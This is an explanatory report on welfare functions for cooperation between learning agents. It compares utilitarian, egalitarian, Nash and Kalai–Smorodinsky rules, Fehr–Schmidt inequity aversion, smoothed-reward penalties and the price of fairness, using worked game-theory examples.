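# Inequity-averse welfare functions: total welfare against fairness when learning agents cooperate

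## What does it mean for learning agents to cooperate well?

A welfare function gives a joint outcome a single score for how good it is for all the parties together. The simplest one adds up what the parties receive. An inequity-averse welfare function also subtracts a penalty for differences in what they receive, so a smaller total that is shared more evenly can score higher than a larger one. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A designer who wants them to cooperate has to specify what counts as cooperating well, and can use either kind of function to do so. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) lists social welfare and fairness among the field's solution concepts, along with equilibrium and Pareto optimality.

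### Agents, policies and payoffs

The problem is most acute when the agents come from different makers. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them, then deploy those systems without coordinating first. The companies are the principals, the parties the agents act for.

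At each step, an agent observes part of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that represents how well the step went for its principal, such as the money saved on a purchase. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. "Repeat whatever the other agent did last" and "accept any offer above 50 with probability 0.9" are both policies.

What a principal cares about is the long run. The value of a pair of policies to one party is the expected sum of that party's rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

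V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.96, a reward of 4 at every step has a value of 4 / (1 − 0.96) = 100, and a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 25. The payoff profile lists these values, one for each party. For repeated games, the figures below use the average per step because it is easier to read, so this profile becomes (4, 1).

A set of policies, one for each party, is a Nash equilibrium if no party can do better by changing only its own policy. If everyone drives on the left, for example, no single driver gains by moving to the right. A set of policies is Pareto-optimal if no other set would make one party better off without making another worse off. If two people divide ten coins, a split of 7 and 3 is Pareto-optimal, and so is 10 and 0, but 4 and 4 with two coins left over is not. Pareto optimality therefore rules out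 waste but does not require fairness.

### Social dilemmas and bargaining problems

Much of the research on cooperation between learning agents has used social dilemmas, in which each party gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets −1; if both defect, each gets −2; if only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does, so in a single round the only equilibrium is mutual defection, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. The only difficulty is the temptation to defect, because mutual cooperation is the one obvious candidate for what the players should aim for.

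Many real interactions lack that feature. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes two people with "the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way", and gives trade between two nations and negotiation between an employer and a union as examples. In this report, a bargaining problem is a situation with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the parties rank differently, though every party prefers some agreement to none.

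*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, illustrates the danger with the economist Thomas Schelling's story of a house sale. A buyer's representative has authority to pay at most $16,000. If the seller knows this, the buyer gets that price, unless the seller has already made a binding commitment to $19,000, in which case there is no sale. A trained policy resembles the representative's instructions because it has a built-in trade-off between its principal's interests and everyone else's, and it may be too late to renegotiate once the agents are at work.

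The running example is a small game called asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Two players each choose a concert, B or S, and neither enjoys a concert alone. If both choose B, the payoffs are (4, 1), with player 1's payoff first. If both choose S, they are (2, 2). If the choices differ, they are (0, 0). Both matching outcomes are equilibria, since a player who switches alone gets nothing. Both are also Pareto-optimal, since switching to any other outcome leaves at least one player worse off. Player 2 is the weaker party because it gains less from the outcome with the highest total, and player 1 is the advantaged party.

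The game has a third equilibrium, in which the players choose randomly and independently. Player 1 plays B two-thirds of the time and player 2 one-third of the time. They then choose different concerts in five rounds out of nine on average, and their average payoffs are about (1.33, 0.67), which is worse for both than meeting at either concert. Failing to coordinate substantially lowers both players' payoffs, even though defection brings no gain.

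A coin flip can also help, provided both players see the same coin. If they agree to play B on heads and S on tails, their expected payoffs are the average of the two outcomes, (3, 1.5). Nash wrote that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let a chance device decide who gains. In a symmetric version of the game, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), the coin nearly settles which agreement to choose, because it gives each player 2.5 without lowering the total. In the asymmetric version, it only adds another candidate between (4, 1) and (2, 2).

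### Four standard welfare functions

Choosing among the candidates requires a welfare function, and there are four standard ones in the bargaining literature. Three measure gains relative to the disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs the parties get if they fail to agree. In the running example, the disagreement point is (0, 0).

Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the payoffs. Egalitarian welfare is the smaller of the two gains, so maximising it means doing as much as possible for the player who gains least. Nash welfare is the product of the gains. The fourth function comes from *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975), which derives it from a different set of axioms. It is based on the most each player could gain from any acceptable agreement, and it selects the Pareto-optimal outcome at which both players get the same fraction of their own maximum.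 In the running example, the maxima are 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2.

| Welfare function | Quantity to maximise | Both play B: (4, 1) | Half and half: (3, 1.5) | Both play S: (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum | **5** | 4.5 | 4 |
| Egalitarian | Smaller gain | 1 | 1.5 | **2** |
| Nash | Product of gains | 4 | **4.5** | 4 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Smaller fraction of own maximum | 0.5 | **0.75** | 0.5 |

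The half-and-half mixture gives the highest Nash welfare of any mixture of B and S. If the players play B in a share p of the rounds and S in the rest, player 1 averages 2 + 2p and player 2 averages 2 − p. Their product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which peaks at p = 1/2.

The last two functions happen to agree in this game. Kıbrıs (2008), in the survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, works through an example where they differ. The European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff t between 0 and 1, which the candidate will charge on European goods. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, the candidate's is the square root of t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The Nash product is highest at a tariff of 1/3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules both give about 0.38, where the two payoffs are equal at 0.62. Maximising the sum gives 1/4, which is the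 lowest of these tariffs and so the worst for the candidate.

Kıbrıs distinguishes two uses of such rules. Nash offered the product as a description of what two rational and equally skilled bargainers would agree on, while others read the same formula as advice to an arbitrator. A principal who selects a training objective is using the rule in the second way, and so has to ask whether its properties are desirable, regardless of how well it predicts what bargainers agree on.

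### Where the four functions differ

Stastny and colleagues compare the functions on five properties, and the table below follows them except in its last entry.

| Property | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen outcome is Pareto-optimal | Yes | Yes, as a added condition | Yes | Yes |
| Swapping the parties' names changes nothing (impartiality) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
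| Rescaling one party's payoffs changes nothing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removing outcomes that were not chosen changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Better options never leave a party worse off | No | Yes | No | Only in part |

The third row matters a good deal for learning agents because a programmer chooses the numbers used as their rewards. Suppose player 2's designer had used a unit one third the size, so that each of that player's payoffs triples. Both playing B now gives (4, 3) and both playing S gives (2, 6). Utilitarian welfare was higher under B but is now higher under S, by 8 to 7. Egalitarian welfare was highest when both always played S. It is now highest when both play B in four rounds out of five and S in the other, for average payoffs of (3.6, 3.6). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions still divide the rounds equally between B and S. Sums, minimums and penalties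 on the gap between the players' rewards make sense only if the players' units of reward are comparable.

The Nash rule satisfies the axiom that removing unchosen outcomes should not change the choice, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not. If every mixture that gives player 1 more than 3 is removed, the Nash choice of (3, 1.5) is still available and still best. The Kalai–Smorodinsky choice moves to about (2.57, 1.71), because player 1's maximum has fallen from 4 to 3. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether one thinks an option nobody chose is irrelevant, or that what a party could have had is a fair consideration in deciding what it should get. Kıbrıs reports that the dispute over this axiom motivated the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

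The last row supposes that playing B together first paid only (2.5, 1) and then improved to (4, 1). No payoff falls, yet player 2 ends up worse off under every rule except the egalitarian one, which keeps player 2 at 2. Under utilitarian welfare, the best outcome shifts from S to B and player 2 drops from 2 to 1. Under Nash welfare, player 2 drops from 2 to 1.5. Stastny and colleagues credit the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with avoiding such losses, but under it player 2 still drops from about 1.71 to 1.5. Kıbrıs states a narrower guarantee, that new options cannot hurt a party if the other party's maximum stays the same. That guarantee doesn't apply here because player 1's maximum rose from 2.5 to 4.

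No function in the table has all five properties, so two principals can reasonably choose different functions. Their agents may then fail to coordinate at all.

### What impartiality rules out

Total welfare and fairness do not always conflict. Stastny and colleagues describe a more lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, whose two equilibria have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal, since player 2 gets 1 more in the second, but they still call the second unreasonable. Its total is 12 rather than 25, the gap between the players is 10 rather than 5, and the worst-off player gets 1 rather than 10.

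This intuition has a short proof if the welfare function is impartial. An impartial function gives (1, 11) the same score as its mirror image, (11, 1). Both players do better under (15, 10) than under (11, 1), so an impartial function that also rewards improvements for everyone must score (15, 10) above (1, 11). The general form of this comparison is called Suppes–Sen dominance. In *Fair bargains*, Mariotti describes it as a weak criterion of impartiality in distributive justice, and shows that an axiom built on it can replace the disputed axiom about unchosen outcomes in the derivation of the Nash rule. This is a reason to consider the product of gains a fair arbitration scheme.

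The same test cannot rank (4, 1) against (2, 2) in the running example. The mirror image of (4, 1) is (1, 4), and neither is better than (2, 2) for both players or worse for both. Impartiality rules out outcomes that one could defend only by favouring a particular player, but it does not settle the choice between a larger total and a more equal split.

Even an excluded outcome may be acceptable if players use it only occasionally, though it would be indefensible in every round. If the players of the lopsided game used (1, 11) in one round out of three and (15, 10) in the others, each would average about 10.33, and egalitarian welfare would be higher than with (15, 10) in every round.

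### Why long play allows many divisions

Agents that meet repeatedly can reach such mixtures by taking turns instead of flipping a coin. In the running example, alternating between B and S gives player 1 an average of (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 and player 2 an average of (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5, apart from a small correction for discounting.

The folk theorems, a family of results in game theory, show that if the players are patient enough and the game goes on long enough, almost any division that gives each player more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium. The threat of retaliation sustains the equilibrium. If one player departs from the agreed pattern, the other changes its policy in a way that lowers the first player's later rewards.

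Suppose both players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. A defector gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, for a total discounted loss of γ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A player therefore does at least as well by cooperating whenever γ is at least 1/2. At γ = 0.96, the loss is 24 times the gain.

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, player 1 can secure an average of 4/3 by randomising, whatever player 2 does, and player 2 can likewise secure 2/3. Every mixture of (4, 1) and (2, 2) gives both players more than that, so every such mixture is an equilibrium payoff of the repeated game. Wasteful divisions can be equilibrium payoffs too, such as (1.5, 0.8), which gives both players less than any of these mixtures. Turn-taking hardly needs a threat here, because a player who breaks the pattern gets 0 in that round. Threats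 matter more in games where a player can profit by breaking the pattern.

This abundance also appears in practice with learning algorithms. In the 2021 draft, Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the repeated game with LOLA, a method in which each learner accounts for how its updates will change what the other learns. Over 40 training runs, nearly all the pairs came close to a Pareto-optimal result, clustering around (4, 1), (3, 1.5) and (2, 2). The agents could remember only the previous round, which was enough for always playing B, alternating, or always playing S. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, and the division between the two agents varied from run to run.

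## How is a dislike of inequality written into an objective?

If a designer wants the division between the parties to stay the same across training runs, the objective has to include a preference about it. The usual way to do this comes from behavioural economics, where it was first used to describe how people behave in experiments. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted one simple model to explain why people tend to share fairly evenly when they bargain in pairs, while the same kind of people accept very lopsided outcomes in competitive markets. They proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes enough to give up money to avoid them, and that the setting determines whether those people can do anything about the inequality.

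### One person's dislike of inequality

For two people with payoffs x₁ and x₂, Fehr and Schmidt give person 1 the utility

U₁ = x₁ − α · max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β · max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

Only one penalty applies at a time. The parameter α measures how much person 1 minds each unit of being behind, and β how much person 1 minds each unit of being ahead. Person 2's utility has the same form with the payoffs swapped. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α, since most people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead.

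At β = 0.5, someone who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. At β = 1, they would be willing to throw a dollar away to narrow the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible. Unlike β, α has no upper limit. Someone who is behind and has α = 4 would give up a dollar to reduce the other person's payoff by $1.25, and some behaviour in experiments looks like this. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder with α = 1/2 rejects any share below a quarter, because at a quarter the penalty for being behind equals the money gained.

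Suppose both players in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky have α = 1/2 and β = 1/4. If both play B, the payoffs are (4, 1) and the gap is 3. Player 1's utility is 4 − 3/4 = 3.25, and player 2's is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. If both play S, each has a utility of 2, and if they choose different concerts, each has 0. Although the players have the same aversion to inequality, player 1 still prefers to meet at B and player 2 prefers to meet at S. Player 2 would now rather attend a concert alone than join player 1 at B, so both playing B is no longer an equilibrium of the single-round game.

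With more than two people, each person compares their own payoff with everyone else's, and the formula averages the penalties. Fehr and Schmidt call this inequity aversion self-centered, because a person in their model does not care about gaps between other people's payoffs.

The same preference can also be written as weights on the other person's payoff. In their review *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) describe a person by two such weights, one for when they are behind and another for when they are ahead. A Fehr–Schmidt person has a weight of β when ahead and −α when behind, so they welcome the other's gain in the first case and dislike it in the second. An altruist has positive weights in both cases.

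### From two preferences to one score

A preference for equality belongs to one person and helps to predict what that person will do, whereas a welfare function is meant to measure what would be good for the two people together, impartially between them. In their survey of models of such preferences, *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) treat the models strictly as explanations of behaviour and set aside any normative implications. The literature on learning agents uses the term "inequity aversion" for both the preference and the welfare function, which makes it easy to apply a conclusion about one to the other.

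There is a simple link between them. Suppose both people have the same α and β, and add up their utilities. Whoever is ahead loses β for each unit of the gap, and whoever is behind loses α, so

U₁ + U₂ = x₁ + x₂ − (α + β) · |x₁ − x₂|

This is inequity-averse welfare with an inequity weight of b = α + β, which is 0.75 in the example. Both playing B scores 5 − 0.75 × 3 = 2.75, which matches the sum of 3.25 and −0.5. Both playing S scores 4, and going to different concerts scores 0. The welfare function therefore ranks meeting at B well above not meeting, although player 2 would rather not meet than meet at B.

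The economists Ulrich Schmidt and Philipp Wichardt (2018), in *Inequity Aversion, Welfare Measurement and the Gini Index*, carry out the same addition for a society of n people and divide by n. They get

W = average income × [1 − (α + β) · G · n/(n − 1)]

where G is the Gini index, the standard measure of income inequality, which is 0 when everyone has the same income. For the payoffs (4, 1), the average is 2.5 and the Gini index is 0.3, so W = 2.5 − 1.5b. That is half of 5 − 3b, as it should be for an average over two people.

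The derivation depends on everyone having the same α and β. Schmidt and Wichardt justify this with the economist John Harsanyi's argument that people's preferences would converge if they judged without knowing which position in society they would occupy. If the preferences differ, the weight on the gap is β₁ + α₂ when person 1 is ahead and α₁ + β₂ when person 2 is. Unless these weights are equal, the sum of their utilities is no longer impartial, and the person who minds inequality more has more influence over which outcomes count as good.

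Schmidt and Wichardt also warn that Fehr and Schmidt probably did not intend the utilities from their formula to be summed across people. A designer can avoid this difficulty by choosing b directly, as a judgement about how much total welfare a unit of equality is worth. The designer then needs no view about how the principals feel, and a company that wants its negotiating system to deal fairly may not feel anything about the gap. The sum of Fehr–Schmidt utilities is then one possible argument for a particular value of b.

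### Three ranges of the inequity weight

Since the gap is the larger payoff minus the smaller, inequity-averse welfare is also a weighted sum:

W = (1 − b) × larger payoff + (1 + b) × smaller payoff

The weight on the smaller payoff is always positive, but the weight on the larger one changes sign at b = 1. The table compares an outcome of (2, 2) with one in which player 1 gets 2 more and player 2 loses nothing.

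| Inequity weight b | Weight on larger payoff | Weight on smaller payoff | Score of (2, 2) | Score of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | **5** |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | **4** | 3 |

As long as b is below 1, a gain to either party raises the score, but a gain to the weaker party raises it more. At b = 1/3, the weights are 2/3 and 4/3, so a unit for the weaker party counts as much as two units for the advantaged party. Moving from (4, 1) to (2, 2) takes 2 from player 1 and gives 1 to player 2, so the two outcomes score equally at this value of b. Both playing B scores higher when b is below 1/3, and both playing S scores higher when it is above.

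At b = 1 the score is twice the smaller payoff, so the function ranks outcomes as egalitarian welfare does with a disagreement point of (0, 0). Both have the weakness that wasting some of the advantaged party's payoff does not lower the score while that party remains ahead, so Pareto optimality must be added as a condition.

When b is above 1, destroying part of the advantaged party's payoff raises the score, even if the weaker party gains nothing. Philosophers call this levelling down. An outcome that maximises the function may then not be Pareto-optimal, depending on which outcomes are available. In Bach or Stravinsky, the function with b = 1.5 selects (2, 2), which is Pareto-optimal. If the only options were (4, 2) and (2, 2), it would still select (2, 2), even though player 1 would get 2 less and player 2 would gain nothing.

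Fehr and Schmidt's limits on individual preferences still allow total utility to rise when money is destroyed. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5, which they allow. Destroying a dollar that belongs to the better-off party lowers that party's utility by only 0.5, because that party also dislikes being ahead. The worse-off party's utility rises by 1, so the sum rises by 0.5, although neither person would have thrown away a dollar of their own. Adding the utilities makes the worse-off party's resentment a reason to harm the other party, which a designer may well want to exclude. The same threshold applies in larger groups. In Schmidt and Wichardt's formula, the highest income has a weight of (1 − b)/n, which is negative when b exceeds 1.

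### Rewards that arrive at different times

The formulas so far compare one payoff with another, but a learning agent receives a stream of rewards, and two agents may be rewarded at different moments. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, identify this as the main obstacle to using the Fehr–Schmidt formula in games with many steps. If one agent finds an apple now and the other finds one three steps later, comparing the rewards at each step produces two inequalities, first in favour of one agent and then in favour of the other, although an observer would see none.

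Hughes and colleagues solve this with smoothed rewards. Each agent has a running total e, which fades a little at every step before the new reward r comes in:

e(t) = γλ · e(t−1) + r(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is another parameter between 0 and 1. The recursion depends only on their product, the memory factor δ. A reward from k steps ago is weighted by δᵏ, so the smoothed reward is the current reward if δ is 0 and the sum of all rewards so far if δ is 1. The recursion has the same form as eligibility traces, a standard method in reinforcement learning for spreading credit over recent steps.

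In the next table, agents A and B each earn 8 once, A at step 1 and B at step 4. The memory factor is 0.5, which is low but keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Step | A's reward | B's reward | A's smoothed reward | B's smoothed reward | Gap in smoothed rewards | Gap in totals so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
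| 4 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 0 |

From step 4 on, the two agents have earned the same amount, but B's smoothed reward is much higher because most of A's has faded. A higher memory factor would shrink this gap. With δ = 0.9, A's smoothed reward at step 4 would still be about 5.8 and the gap about 2.2.

Hughes and colleagues then put smoothed rewards into the Fehr–Schmidt penalties and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. At each step, an agent receives its actual reward minus a penalty averaged over the other agents, which is α times the gap if its smoothed reward is behind the other agent's and β times the gap if it is ahead. This is still a single agent's preference. Their best results in social dilemmas came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If two agents both had those values, the sum of their utilities would put a weight of 5.05 on the gap between their smoothed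 rewards. As a welfare function, that sum would be far into the range where destroying rewards raises the score. In their set-up, however, no agent maximises the sum, and a large α motivates agents who have fallen behind to fine the ones who took too much.

### The welfare function for a pair of learning agents

Stastny and colleagues turn the same ingredients into a welfare function, which they use in *Normative Disagreement* alongside the utilitarian one:

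W = V₁ + V₂ − β · E|e₁(t) − e₂(t)|

V₁ and V₂ are the two parties' long-run values, e₁ and e₂ are their smoothed rewards, and E is the expected value. A single penalty weight applies whichever party is ahead, so the function is impartial.

The formula leaves open which step t refers to. The March 2021 draft by Stastny and colleagues suggests an answer, because there the penalty is part of the reward at every step:

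r₁(t) + r₂(t) − α · max(e₁(t) − e₂(t), 0) − β · max(e₂(t) − e₁(t), 0)

(The draft prints r₁ twice, evidently a slip for r₁ + r₂.) Its α and β are not those of Fehr and Schmidt. In the draft, α applies when player 1 is ahead and β when player 2 is ahead, so the function is impartial only if the two are equal. The literature uses these two letters in several ways:

| Source | What the formula describes | α | β |
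|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt, 1999 | One person's utility | Dislike of being behind | Dislike of being ahead |
| Fehr and Charness | One person's utility | Weight on the other's payoff when behind | Weight on the other's payoff when ahead |
| Hughes and colleagues | One agent's reward at each step | Dislike of being behind | Dislike of being ahead |
| Stastny and colleagues, draft | Joint reward at each step | Penalty when player 1 is ahead | Penalty when player 2 is ahead |
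| Stastny and colleagues, *Normative Disagreement* | Joint welfare | Not used | Penalty whoever is ahead |

Stastny and colleagues chose this function and the utilitarian one largely for convenience, "not because they have particularly compelling normative properties". They are convenient because both admit a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a situation as the reward at this step plus the discounted value of the next situation. Standard reinforcement learning relies on that structure. A penalty on the gap in smoothed rewards fits it, provided the learner tracks the smoothed rewards as part of the situation. Penalizing the gap in lifetime payoffs fits less easily, because nobody knows that gap until the game is over.

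What the function penalises is therefore the gap in recent rewards, and its β is not the inequity weight b. If the penalty applies at every step, with later steps discounted as rewards are, one can work out how the two are related. Suppose player 1 is always ahead and receives one more unit of reward. The gap in smoothed rewards grows by 1 now, by δ at the next step, by δ² at the one after, and so on. Discounted, these increases add up to

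1 + γδ + (γδ)² + … = 1 / (1 − γδ)

The function penalises the same unit of inequality at every step until it has faded. As long as the same party stays ahead, this is equivalent to a penalty on the lifetime gap with b = β / (1 − γδ). With the γ of 0.96 that Stastny and colleagues use and an illustrative memory factor δ of 0.9, the multiplier on β is about 7.4. A β of 0.05 then corresponds to a b of about 0.37, which is enough to favour S over B in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. A β of 0.2 looks mild, but it corresponds to a b of about 1.5, at which the function's value would rise if the advantaged party were made worse off. Someone setting β by trial and error could reach such values without noticing.

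The smoothed penalty and the penalty on lifetime payoffs are no longer equivalent when the lead passes from one party to the other. A lifetime comparison lets an early lead for one party cancel a later lead for the other, whereas the smoothed penalty counts both. The smoothed penalty is never smaller than the corresponding lifetime penalty, and it is larger whenever the parties take turns being ahead. How much larger depends on the memory factor and on how quickly they alternate.

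The formula also penalizes inequality that results from a fair coin toss. In the symmetric version of the game, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), suppose one toss at the start decides which concert the players attend in every round. Both players have the same expected payoff, so a penalty on the gap between expected payoffs would be zero. The formula instead penalizes the expected size of the gap, which is 1 in every round however the coin lands.

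Alternatively, t could be a single step late in the game. An early advantage would then hardly count, because with a memory factor of 0.9 a reward from 50 steps earlier keeps about half a percent of its size. One party could collect nearly everything in the first half of a long game, and the function would measure almost no inequality at the end. The step-by-step reading is more plausible because it avoids this problem and matches the draft.

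### Other ways to favour equality

A straight-line penalty tends to favour all-or-nothing choices, a drawback that Fehr and Schmidt point out in their survey. It predicts that someone who divides a sum of money alone will give the other person nothing if their β is below 0.5 and half if it is above. Many real people give something in between. The choice that maximises the welfare function jumps in the same way. If the players attend B in a share p of the rounds and S in the rest, their total is 4 + p and the gap between their average payoffs is 3p, so the score is 4 + p(1 − 3b). The best p is 1 when b is below 1/3 and 0 when it is above, and every p scores the same when b is exactly 1/3, so a compromise is never the unique best choice.

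Curved functions do select compromises. The best known are those behind the Atkinson index, a measure of income inequality named after the economist Anthony Atkinson. They replace the ordinary average of the payoffs with one that gives more influence to low values:

M = [(x₁^(1−ε) + x₂^(1−ε)) / 2]^(1/(1−ε))

The parameter ε sets the aversion to inequality. At ε = 0, M is the ordinary average. As ε approaches 1, M approaches the geometric mean, √(x₁x₂), and as ε grows without limit, M approaches the smaller payoff. If both parties received M, the outcome would be just as good as the actual unequal one. The index is the fraction by which M falls short of the ordinary average. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* interprets an index of 0.162 as a 16.2 percent loss of welfare due to inequality. For payoffs of (4, 1) with ε = 1, the average is 2.5 and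 M is 2, so the loss is 20 percent.

In the running example, the best share of rounds at B is 1 for any ε up to 0.5, one half at ε = 1 and about a quarter at ε = 2. Setting ε = 1 selects the same outcome as Nash welfare, because maximising the geometric mean also maximises the product. As long as payoffs are positive and ε is finite, M rises with each party's payoff, so a designer can increase the aversion to inequality without rewarding levelling down.

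Another way to rule out levelling down is to combine the total with the smallest payoff. Fehr and Schmidt's survey describes such a function, by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, which gives a weight m between 0 and 1 to the smallest payoff and 1 − m to the sum. For two parties, this equals (1 − m) × the larger payoff plus the smaller payoff. It ranks all outcomes the same way as inequity-averse welfare with an inequity weight b below 1 if m = 2b/(1 + b). For example, b = 1/3 corresponds to m = 1/2. No permitted value of m corresponds to a b above 1.

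Curvature is a problem when rewards can be negative, as they often are for learning agents. The inequality measure in Bolton and Ockenfels's *ERC* (2000), developed at about the same time as Fehr and Schmidt's, has the same problem. In the ERC model, people care about their own payoff and their share of the total, and for a given payoff they prefer an equal share. For two people with positive payoffs, its predictions are often similar to those of Fehr and Schmidt's model. With more people, each person compares their payoff with the average instead of with every other person's, so someone with a below-average income might want to reduce the income of someone even poorer.

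Shares are also undefined when the total is zero and can mislead when it is negative. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the lone defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3, the total is −3. The cooperator's share is then 100 percent and the defector's is 0, as if the cooperator had taken everything. The defector's payoff minus the cooperator's is 3, which correctly shows the defector ahead.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, apply a curved function to learning agents. For two agents it is

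u = [α · (own return)^ρ + (1 − α) · (other's return)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In this formula, α is the weight on the agent's own return and ρ controls the concern for equality. If α is 1/2, both agents have the same objective, the Atkinson average with ρ = 1 − ε. With any other α, the formula represents one agent's preference. Wei and colleagues set α to 0.3 in their main comparisons, so each agent gave more weight to its partner's return than to its own. The formula ignores inequality when ρ = 1, where u is a plain weighted sum, although they describe ρ = 0 as that setting.

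Wei and colleagues also replace the smoothed past rewards used by Hughes and colleagues with returns, the discounted sums of rewards still to come. They argue that agents who judge by past outcomes do badly in highly random environments. Using returns also brings the penalty closer to lifetime payoffs.

Fractional powers of negative numbers are not defined, so Wei and colleagues compute the function separately for positive and negative returns and subtract the second result from the first. This reverses the preference for equality when both parties are losing. With α = 1/2 and ρ = 1/2, an outcome in which one agent loses 3 and the other loses nothing scores −0.75. If each loses 1.5, the score is −1.5, so the function ranks the unequal losses higher. The straight-line penalty gives −3 − 3b for the unequal losses and −3 for the equal ones, so it ranks the equal losses higher for any positive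 b.

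## What does equality cost, and is it worth the price?

A designer who gives equality any weight accepts that the parties will sometimes receive less in total. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, moving from (4, 1) to (2, 2) lowers total welfare by 1 and closes a payoff gap of 3, so the preferred outcome changes at an inequity weight b of 1/3.

### How the cost changes along the way

Mixtures of the two concerts trade total welfare for equality at this same constant rate, so with the straight-line penalty, no mixture scores higher than both unmixed concerts.

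The half-and-half mixture maximizes Nash welfare, which depends on percentage changes in payoffs. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) describes the underlying test, in which a transfer is justified if it raises one party's payoff by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. At (4, 1), a small move toward S might lower player 1's payoff by 0.04, or 1 percent, and raise player 2's by 0.02, or 2 percent, so the move is justified. At (3, 1.5) the two percentages are equal, and beyond that point player 1's percentage loss is larger than player 2's percentage gain.

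The straight-line penalty can also produce a compromise if each further reduction in inequality loses more total welfare than the last. Suppose the best available payoffs lie on the curve x²/16 + y²/4 = 1, where x is player 1's payoff and y is player 2's. As in the running example, player 1 can get at most 4 and player 2 at most 2.

| Inequity weight b | Best payoffs | Total | Gap | Share of the largest total lost |
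|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3.58, 0.89) | 4.47 | 2.68 | 0 |
| 1/3 | (2.83, 1.41) | 4.24 | 1.41 | 5% |
| 0.6 or more | (1.79, 1.79) | 3.58 | 0 | 20% |

Full equality again lowers total welfare by an average of a third of a unit per unit of gap closed, but this average uses only the two ends of the curve and hides how uneven the loss is. Closing the first 1.27 units lowers total welfare by only 0.23, while closing the remaining 1.41 lowers it by another 0.66.

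Whatever the shape of the frontier, b limits how much total welfare the function can give up. Suppose the largest possible total is T, with a gap of G, and the inequity-averse choice has a total of t and a gap of g. The inequity-averse choice scores at least as high, so t − bg ≥ T − bG, and therefore

T − t ≤ b(G − g)

If payoffs cannot be negative, G is at most T, so the loss is at most a fraction b of the largest total. With b = 0.1, agents that find the best outcome lose at most 10 percent of that total.

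These losses in total welfare arise because player 1 cannot pass rewards to player 2. If player 1 could hand over 1.5 of its 4, the two would be equal without lowering the total. Each would have 2.5, which is better for both than (2, 2).

### The price of fairness

Bertsimas and colleagues introduced a general measure of such losses, the price of fairness. It is the share of the largest possible total that a fair rule gives up:

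price of fairness = (largest total − total under the fair rule) / largest total

In the running example, the price is 20 percent for (2, 2) and 10 percent for (3, 1.5).

Their motivating case is air traffic, where delays cost US airlines an estimated $10 billion in the year to September 2008. Researchers had proposed schedules that would cut the total cost dramatically, but most remained unused, apparently because some airlines would have done worse than under the existing arrangements. If some parties would refuse the outcome with the largest total, the price of fairness overstates how much total welfare is lost by using a fair rule.

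The bounds in *The Price of Fairness* hold when a central decision maker knows everyone's preferences and fully controls the outcome. Payoffs cannot be negative, and the set of achievable payoff profiles must be compact (bounded and including its edges) and convex (any mixture of two achievable profiles is also achievable, for example by a lottery). The main result also requires every party to have the same maximum payoff.

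Bertsimas and colleagues study two fairness rules. Proportional fairness extends Nash welfare to any number of parties. Max-min fairness divides each party's payoffs by that party's own maximum, then raises the lowest result as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. For two parties this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so in the running example it selects (3, 1.5) rather than (2, 2).

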